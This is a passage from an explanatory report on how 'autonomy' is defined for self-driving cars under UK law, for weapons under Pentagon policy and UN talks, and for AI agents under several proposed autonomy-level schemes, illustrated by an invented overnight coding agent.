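*New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the bans on "automated" and "autonomous" apply only to descriptions of the whole vehicle. A manufacturer may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking" because the phrase describes a function. The restrictions take effect on 7 January 2027, and the maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

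Section 79 covers any commercial communication that is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* lists "robotaxi" and "AI driver" under this second offence. Tesla's product name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" contains a restricted term, while "Autopilot" would have to be judged under section 79.

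Neither offence requires proof that a label misled anyone. Section 78 requires only that the word was used, and section 79 requires only that confusion was likely. This makes the rules easier to enforce than a claim like the one in the Benavides case, but a conviction would not be evidence that a particular driver had misunderstood a car.

ITS UK (2025), an industry body for transport technology, supported protecting some terms but warned that this could itself cause confusion, because automated vehicles will arrive in stages and with different functions. It also noted that people will come across the technology in buses and taxis, not just in cars they buy.

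### The law and the pilots in late 2026

Most of the scheme is not yet in use. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles*. In *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027.

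The marketing restrictions will therefore take effect months before the first authorisation. Between those dates, sellers could legally call a car self-driving only if the government had listed it under a 2018 law. The Department for Transport treats cars listed under that law as authorised for this purpose.

Pilot services have a separate permit scheme. In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced that companies could run small taxi and bus services without a safety driver from spring 2026, and the scheme opened on 15 May 2026. But in September, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

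Uber and the British company Wayve instead began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under ordinary private-hire licences. Wayve calls this the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service. Every car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the journey. By the definition in section 1, a car isn't travelling autonomously while its driver is ready to intervene.

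The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that ministers grant the permits, although Transport for London must consent to services in the capital. The committee wants Transport for London to have the licensing power. The committee also heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill in a car with no driver. A human driver might notice and stop, but an operator would need some way of finding out.

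### One threshold for many arrangements

The Law Commissions accept that the technology forms a continuum, but they defend a sharp legal line by arguing that "humans either pay attention or they do not". This oversimplifies how attention works, since the drivers in the AAA Foundation's experiment knew that they had to pay attention and many still responded slowly. The distinction works better as a rule about blame, because it would be unfair to tell people that they may look away and then punish them for what they didn't see.

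Still, vehicles on the same side of the line can differ greatly. The driver is fully responsible whether a car needs correcting every mile or every 10,000 miles, though in the second case the driver is much more likely to have stopped watching. Likewise, a taxi could be authorised whether it needs help every hour or once a year. The authorisation has to specify places and circumstances, but not how often the vehicle needs help or how many vehicles each assistant serves. Ministers could require companies to report these figures, which would be sensible.

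Naming a responsible company also achieves little unless somebody can check what it does, and the Act gives the transport secretary strong powers to do so. The secretary can demand information, require a company to produce staff for interview, and obtain a warrant to search its premises. These staff need no other connection with the United Kingdom, so they could include remote assistants in the Philippines. A British minister investigating whether a taxi still passed the self-driving test could demand the figures on requests for help that the American companies refused to give Markey.

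However, the public might not see the figures. Disclosing information obtained in this way is an offence unless the company consents or the law specifically allows it. The minister must publish a yearly report on how well authorised vehicles perform, but the Act doesn't require the report to cover remote assistance.

Inspectors also depend on what the cars record. When the Law Commissions reported in 2022, the United Nations rules required a car to log when its lane-keeping feature was on and any collision it detected. The rules did not require the car to log its location, and did not specify which collisions it had to detect. Specialists from the International Telecommunication Union warned that if such a car hit a pedestrian with no witnesses, there would be no clear way to establish what had happened. The Law Commissions recommended that cars record their location, and left the standards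 for detecting and recording collisions to later work.

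## Weapons: autonomy levels, "the loop" and human judgement

Military writers ask whether a person is in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle in which a weapon finds a target and attacks it. Scharre matches these phrases to the usual military terms. A human is *in the loop* of a semiautonomous machine, which stops and waits for a person; *on the loop* of a supervised one, which a person can interrupt; and *out of the loop* of a fully autonomous one, which nobody can interrupt. British law similarly treats a car as travelling autonomously only while nobody is watching it with a view to immediate intervention.

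These terms describe a single step well but a whole weapon poorly. One example is a hypothetical gun that protects an airfield from small drones.

| Step | What happens | Where the operator is |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The radar picks out an object 4 km away from thousands of faint echoes that nobody looks at | Out of the loop |
| Identify | Software labels the object a hostile drone, and the operator can correct the label | On the loop |
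| Select | The gun waits until the operator picks the drone as a target | In the loop |
| Fire | Software aims and times a burst too short for anyone to interrupt | Out of the loop |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a "human in the loop" because of the third row. But if the software labels a rescue helicopter as a drone and the operator misses the mistake, the operator will choose from a list that is already wrong.

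The operator's position can also change with the number of targets. A drone flying at 40 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover the 4 km. An operator facing ten drones has ten seconds for each, and one facing fifty has two. At that point the crew may well switch the gun to a mode in which software selects the targets and the operator can only stop an attack, which moves the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

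### Three meanings of autonomy

Scharre argues that people use "autonomy" for three separate things:

- *the command relationship* between the person and the machine, which the loop terms describe
- *the complexity of the machine*, from a tripwire to software that learns
- *the type of decision* that the machine makes, and how much harm it could do

These vary independently. A land mine is very simple, has nobody in the loop once a soldier has armed it, and can kill. A thermostat that learns a family's habits is much more complex and also has nobody in the loop while the family is out, but if it goes wrong, the house only gets cold.

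Some disagreements about autonomy are about which of the three senses the speakers mean. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, reserves "autonomous" for systems that can choose between courses of action and respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A mine isn't autonomous under this definition, which concerns complexity, no matter how long it lies unattended. It is autonomous under a definition based on the command relationship, so two people could agree on every fact about the mine and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

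Scharre concludes that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term, because no machine will perform every military task and people will still choose each machine's mission. This seems right for a machine as a whole, but the term can have a fairly clear meaning for a single function, such as choosing whom to attack.

### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Pentagon's own advisers on the Defense Science Board had already recommended that it give up levels of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues quoted this report's criticisms of Sheridan's scale. The board's main objection was that levels draw attention to the computer, when the results depend on how the computer and its operators work together.

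The board thought this caused practical problems. The armed services had turned Sheridan's list into development plans, with milestones for what the computer should be able to do. The resulting designs were brittle, and the services had to add people to compensate. The board also found that new capabilities encouraged commanders to ask for more. Planners had expected to keep 20 surveillance drone patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 around the clock. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol.

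The board proposed that designers ask three questions about each system instead of using levels. The first is who holds each function, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. The second is how this changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. The third is what each use of autonomy makes worse elsewhere, for example when software that follows a plan efficiently is slow to detect that the plan no longer makes sense.

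Suppose a drone is searching for a missile launcher. Before take-off, the commander sets the search area and software plans the route. During the search, software flies the drone and sorts the pictures, a sensor operator decides what they show, and a team leader decides whether to send a second drone. If the radio link fails, software flies the drone home. However, the most efficient search route may keep the drone over a valley that the launcher left an hour ago.

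This is far more informative than a level, but it's a tool for designers and doesn't directly address who can stop the system or how quickly. The board also had a reason to play down independence. It wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy and worried that the word made commanders imagine computers running out of control. It assured them that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", which could be true even of a missile supervised only by the officer who launched it an hour earlier.

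### Directive 3000.09

Four months later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target and has no numbered levels.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Possibly nothing |
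| Autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Possibly nothing |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Stop the attack before it does "unacceptable levels of damage" |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop", supervised ones to "on the loop" and autonomous ones to "out of the loop". The match is loose. Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous in the directive, so "autonomous" doesn't imply that nobody can intervene. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even if nobody can call it back. A supervised autonomous weapon may therefore be easier to stop than a semi-autonomous one.

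Some semi-autonomous missiles don't start searching for their target until they are well on their way. This is acceptable under the directive if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the missile will find only the chosen target when its seeker switches on. Suppose a ship fires such a missile at a frigate 100 km away. At 250 metres per second the missile needs 400 seconds to get there, in which time a frigate doing 30 knots can travel about 6 km. The crew has in effect chosen the target if the ocean is empty, but in a busy strait the missile might select between the frigate and a tanker.

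The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests this distinction with a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scatters during the 20 minutes before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. At 30 km/h, a tank could be anywhere within 10 km of where it started, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. If the drones search all of it, the commander has probably selected little more than whatever tanks are in that area.

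### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known provision requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people have read it that way. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control.

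The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds, attacks and destroys radars by itself. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A commander who sends one into an area for an hour, knowing what kinds of radar are there, is exercising judgement about the use of force, even though the drone selects the radar and the commander may learn which one only afterwards.

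The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. This flexibility is defensible, since a crew under rocket attack has seconds to respond, while a commander planning a raid may have days. But like "ample time" in the MASS Code, "appropriate" sets no minimum, so an outsider who knows that a weapon complies still can't tell whether anyone approves its targets.

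The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the attack or request input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

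Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they target objects and not people. The second exemption makes sense militarily, but it covers situations in which supervisors have the least time to think.

### The changes in 2023 and 2026

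The 2023 revision left most of this in place. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the changes were not radical, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

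One change does affect where control sits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to make sure that a weapon would not select new targets by itself if it lost its radio link. The 2023 policy section instead exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode meant to work autonomously. This condition covers every mode, not just the one that follows a lost link, but it decides only whether officials must review the weapon.

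On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that AI systems in service should be "robust, steerable, controllable" and keep clear lines of accountability. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, concerned that a rapid rewrite might reduce testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no new version seems to have appeared since.

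*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the update should cover targeting software as well as drones and missiles. If a program picks a building and sends its coordinates to a missile, anyone who inspects only the missile will miss how the target was chosen. This is a good point, but Bondar and Mande would include any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could take in a program that schedules fuel deliveries. Their narrower wording, about software that selects and engages targets, would be easier to apply.

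### Weapons whose labels people dispute

A weapon's label can overstate its independence. Just Security reports that the American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said the operator still made the final decision to attack or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. Like NASA's Mars rovers, the drone could apparently do more alone than its users allowed.

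The autonomy of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone is disputed. Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and drone, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this. A semi-autonomous weapon can also finish an attack after losing contact if a person has already chosen the target, so the missing link doesn't prove that the drone was fully autonomous. Settling the question would require evidence of who chose the targets, and when.

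CSIS is inconsistent about Russia's V2U drone. It says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the "fully autonomous" V2U. Later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements might be compatible if "end-to-end" and "fully" mean different things, but a reader can't tell whether they do. None of these three cases shows that a label misled a soldier or a buyer.

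### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shows that a supervisor's power to decide can be of little use. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects, and its crew can either let the system engage them automatically or decide for themselves whether to fire.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its board of inquiry's findings, the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because its descent fitted the criteria for one. Those criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder, which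 should have identified it as friendly, did not respond, probably because of a fault.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and the training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The board also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor. The word referred to the crew working without a full link to its headquarters, not to the software. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which also left the crew with a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace.

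On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, apparently after the system misidentified the aircraft as a missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking it, but nobody was hurt.

In a January 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, a Pentagon task force found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make that possible.

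With so many friendly sorties and so few missiles, trusting the software was dangerous even if it rarely made mistakes. Suppose it mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. That would produce about four false alarms over the campaign, alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. An operator who saw the same symbol each time would need other information to tell which alarms were false.

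In the Tornado case the crew launched the missile, so people were in the loop for firing, but they were barely in it for identification because they depended on the software's classification and had little with which to check it. A working link to headquarters or narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado, but simply requiring a human in the loop would not have. The crew's trust came from their training, and there is no sign that an autonomy label misled them. The Defense Science Board's 2012 report nevertheless drew on the Patriot's history in warning that more autonomous systems could fail in new ways, including by causing friendly-fire deaths.

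### Meaningful human control

Cases like these help explain why campaigners wanted more than a person at the controls. In 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It argued that someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have such control. In later papers it asked for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, a chance to intervene in time, and people who can be held to account.

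The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under *tracking*, the whole system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects.

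The Patriot that hit the Tornado failed the tracking condition because it responded to a flight path and a silent transponder, not to its commanders' reasons for sparing friendly aircraft. It arguably failed the tracing condition too, since the crew didn't properly understand how often the software might be wrong, and the programmers were not there to see how the army used their criteria. A missile fired at a lone warship in an empty sea could meet both conditions even though nobody could call it back. On this account, direct control by an operator is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

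That seems a better description of what went wrong in 2003 than any of the loop terms. Its weakness is that control can end up a long way from the action. A designer who understood the weapon thoroughly and accepted responsibility for it five years ago might satisfy the tracing condition, but that would not help a soldier who sees the weapon turning towards a school bus and needs to know who can stop it now.

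Others object that "meaningful human control" is too vague. Just Security calls it as ambiguous as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, pointed out in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the idea had broad support but no consensus on what it required. She thought some vagueness could help states agree on rules for a changing technology, but argued that existing humanitarian law should set a minimum for any interpretation. The US government has preferred to speak of judgement because "control" can suggest that somebody must operate the weapon by hand.

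### The United Nations talks

Governments decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. They met informally from 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban. The United States does not support one, arguing that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians.

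Definitions have been one of the main obstacles to agreeing on a ban. If a state takes "autonomous" to mean that no person can intervene, it can support a ban and keep all its supervised air defences. Under the Pentagon's definition, it would have to give them up or negotiate an exception.

In 2023 governments asked the experts to draft elements of an international agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The UN's target, also set in 2023, was a binding treaty by 2026.

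### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the meaning of "fully autonomous weapons" became part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Pentagon policy required its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

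Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a public statement on 26 February. He described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He said that today's AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, though they might one day prove necessary, and he did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes.

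The three descriptions, including the directive's, don't cover the same weapons, so the two sides may not have wanted the same thing.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | "Fully autonomous" for Anthropic? | "Without human involvement"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator picks a tank and a missile homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Software picks incoming rockets to shoot down, and a crew can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Probably not | No |
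| A commander picks an area and an hour, software picks the tanks, and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes | Arguably not, since a commander decided to send it |

Anthropic and the Pentagon could disagree about the weapon in the last row. Anthropic's limit would rule it out. The Pentagon could build it and still say truthfully that a person was involved, because choosing where and when to use a weapon counts as human judgement under its own policy.

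"Any lawful use" would not have closed the gap either. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit such weapons, and the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can revise or, in part, waive. Anthropic wanted the limit in the contract, where the Pentagon couldn't change it alone. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. People can reasonably disagree about which of them should decide, but a contract that specified who selects the target and who can stop the attack would at least have clarified what they disagreed about.

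## AI agents: what the proposed autonomy levels measure

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an AI agent by connecting it to *tools*, programs that can search the web, edit a file or send an email. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. An agent may repeat this hundreds of times before finishing a task.

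*Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on how the law treats AI agents, locates an agent's autonomy largely in the software around the model: its standing instructions, its permissions to use other programs, the sealed-off environment it runs in, and the code that coordinates its steps. The developer and the company that deploys the agent usually set these, so both have some control before a user types anything.

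"Agent" is about as imprecise as "autonomous". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Neither definition specifies whether anyone approves the system's actions. The paper also cites Shome and colleagues, who found that people using agents were unsure of their own role, and that some misunderstood when they needed to take over. This finding doesn't show that the word "agent" caused the confusion.

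### A coding agent at work overnight

An invented example makes the proposed levels easier to compare. At 6 p.m. a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to speed up the shop's search page, then goes home until 8 a.m. The agent may freely edit a separate copy of the shop's code, in a system that keeps every earlier version. It can't publish anything to the live website without the programmer's approval. A second model reads each action as it happens and can pause the agent.

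| Controller | What they determine | What they could do at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and the agent's default limits | Cut off access to the model |
| The shop | Which files and tools the agent can use, and the rule about publishing | Withdraw its permissions, if anyone is on duty |
| Programmer | The task, and whether to publish | Nothing while asleep |
| Agent | Every edit | Stop, or wait for help |
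| Monitoring model | Whether the agent may continue | Pause it within seconds |

### The user's role

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They propose five levels, each named after the user's role, and several later schemes build on these levels.

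| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit its work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Does the work, and asks only when stuck or before consequential actions | Approve, reject, or supply things such as passwords |
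| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level. At Level 1 it suggests search terms while the user does the research. At Level 3 it finds the literature itself but checks its references with the user. At Level 4 it picks a format for the report and asks only for confirmation, and at Level 5 it delivers the finished report. The example supports their claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

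The proposal also separates autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

The shop's coding agent is at Level 4, because the programmer only has to approve publishing. That level accurately describes the programmer's role, but not the roles of the shop or the monitoring model.

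The level doesn't guarantee that the approver is a person, either. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent, so the chatbot is that agent's user. If the shop installs a scheduling agent that assigns the coding work and approves the results, the coding agent is still at Level 4 and still has an approver, but the live website can change without any person approving it.

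This definition is reasonable for engineers, who need to know what an agent requires from whatever calls it. But it makes the level much less useful to anyone trying to find where humans have control. The monitoring model isn't a user because it didn't request the work, so its power to pause the agent doesn't affect the level.

### Levels adapted from cars

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the six SAE levels of driving automation to AI agents. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Such direction or control usually comes from a person or group they call the "principal".

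- **A.0:** the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1:** it can do a single task, and the principal directly oversees the rest.
- **A.2:** it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time.
- **A.3:** it can do most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- **A.4:** it can do all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold.
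- **A.5:** it can do all tasks without oversight.

The SAE levels work largely because SAE breaks driving into defined parts, which makes it clear what doing "all" of it means. The adaptation loses that clarity because a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tasks, so it's hard to tell whether it can do a range of them or most of them.

The ratings also mix what a system can do with how much people oversee it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet A.3. AlphaGo chose its own moves in the board game Go but needed people to start and end the games, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, could operate a web browser. The shop's agent can reasonably be rated A.3 if publishing counts as a critical decision, or A.4 if working in a separate copy of the code counts as "certain circumstances". The choice matters because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that A.4 agents may need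 continuous monitoring and a way to override them.

Besides autonomy, they rate the complexity of an agent's goals, the breadth of its abilities, and its *efficacy*, which depends on both how much the agent can change and where it acts. This improves on a single number, since a mistake in a game matters less than a mistake in traffic. But efficacy still merges two different things into one rating, so an agent with complete control of a simulation gets E.3, and so does a robot that can make only minor changes in the physical world.

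The shop's agent acts in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a "mediated" environment, because its work reaches the outside world only through a person's decision. Without the approval gate, the environment would no longer be mediated, but it wouldn't be simulated or physical either. Live websites and bank accounts don't fit any of their three categories well.

### What the agent can reach and undo

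In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) keep the five user roles as levels of autonomy and add five levels of agency. They use "agency" to mean what an agent can see and affect in its surroundings.

| Agency level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about text that someone gives it |
| 2 | Use safe local tools with no outside access |
| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them |
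| 4 | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

Autonomy depends on whether a person must approve an action, and agency on whether anyone can undo it. Safin and Balta also let the ratings change within a task, since a required human check lowers autonomy only at that step. The shop's agent therefore rates 5 for autonomy and 4 for agency while it edits the copy overnight, then 4 for autonomy and 5 for agency when it publishes. This follows their main advice to limit an agent's reach where people have less chance to correct it.

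The pairs are more informative than one level, but "cheap to undo" is a matter of judgement. In one of the cases, a public body uses an agent to classify incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department. In the original design, an expert approved every email. As the software became more accurate, the designers dropped that check and sent experts only the documents it classified with low confidence.

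Safin and Balta rate the emails as agency level 4, partly because recipients can correct mistakes. That seems too generous, since someone who receives the wrong document can send it on but can't unread it, which matters if it contains personal data.

Their scheme also differs from Feng and colleagues' because it counts replacing a person with a second agent as an increase in autonomy. If the shop's scheduling agent took over the approvals, the coding agent's setup would become more autonomous under their scheme but stay at 4 under the original five levels.

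### What the agent could do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme for use at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. The scheme has one scale for what a system can do and another for what the company allows it to do.

| Level | Capability (C) | What people do at this level of permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns results when called | Carry out the task, using the agent as a tool ("hands on") |
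| 2 | Reasons and gives advice | Decide and act on the advice ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete defined tasks | Supervise ("eyes on") |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Set goals and limits ("mind on") |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts | Set policies ("mind off") |

Reviewers rate the capability first, which caps the permission they can grant. They then consider the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they grant a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

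One of ExxonMobil's systems finds gaps in drilling data, works out the cause and starts a repair job. Each component is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system at C4 because the components can pursue a broader goal together. The company allows it only A3, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only give advice (A2), because nobody can undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well.

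A single number would hide the gap between what these systems can do and what the company lets them do. The shop's agent is probably at C4, the level where Zheng and colleagues put advanced coding agents.

Its permission level is harder to determine. At A3, an agent may act without approval if its actions are reversible or have some other safeguard. Zheng and colleagues count changes to stored code as reversible, so the overnight edits fit A3, and the publishing fits because the programmer approves it. But A3 is also the "eyes on" level, and nobody watches this agent for most of the night. By that standard it is at A4, where people set the goal and don't supervise the steps.

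### Other scales and conflicting words

Lassiter and Bent sort autonomy scales by whether they rate the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Morris and colleagues (2023) rate the agent's role, calling the AI a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent as its autonomy increases. Their "consultant" is an AI at Level 2, while for Feng and colleagues it is a person at Level 3. "Collaborator" is Level 3 on the Morris scale and Level 2 on the Feng scale. "A consultant-level agent" could easily mean an AI that advises a person or an AI that a person advises, though there is no sign that this has misled a buyer.

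The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has four autonomy levels. At the lowest, the system only makes recommendations. The other three correspond to a human being in, on and out of the loop.

According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD uses "agency" in another sense, to mean a system's ability to form its own goals, reason over the long term and adapt its strategy. A simple program that pays invoices every Friday has almost no agency in this sense, but it would be at the top of Safin and Balta's scale because payments are hard to reverse. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, uses "autonomy" only for automation without a human in the loop, not for "independent volition".

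*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, gives an autonomy level to each type of action instead of to the agent. An agent that tests security by attacking software might safely attack an isolated copy with little supervision but need approval before it touches a live system, so the paper calls "should the tester be autonomous?" the wrong question. At L0 a person does the work, at L1 the AI advises, at L2 a person approves each action, at L3 the AI acts within preset limits, and at L4 it is fully autonomous.

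The highest level allowed depends on how harmful, reversible and urgent the action is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. Urgency depends on how much time is available for the decision relative to the time a competent person needs to review it. Requiring a person's approval is useless if the decision can't wait for them, as with the ship's sleeping master.

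Under this scheme, the shop's overnight edits are running at L4, because L3 requires a person who can stop the agent in real time and nobody is awake to do that. The paper allows L4 only for harmless, easily reversed actions with a reliable independent check. Edits to a separate copy of a search page may well qualify if good automated tests exist. Otherwise the shop should put someone on call.

### One agent under seven schemes

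| Scheme | What the number measures | The shop's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Capability mixed with oversight | A.3 or A.4 |
| Safin and Balta | The user's role, and separately the agent's reach | Edits: autonomy 5, agency 4. Publishing: autonomy 4, agency 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability, and separately permission | C4, and A3 or A4 |
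| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Level 4, "expert" |
| OECD | A person's say over an action | Edits: highest of four levels. Publishing: second lowest |
| *Builder, Defender, Breaker* | Human control over each type of action | Edits: L4. Publishing: L2 |

The number 4 appears in most rows, but its meaning differs. It can refer to a user who gives approval, changes that are easy to undo, skill at open-ended work, or people who find out only afterwards.

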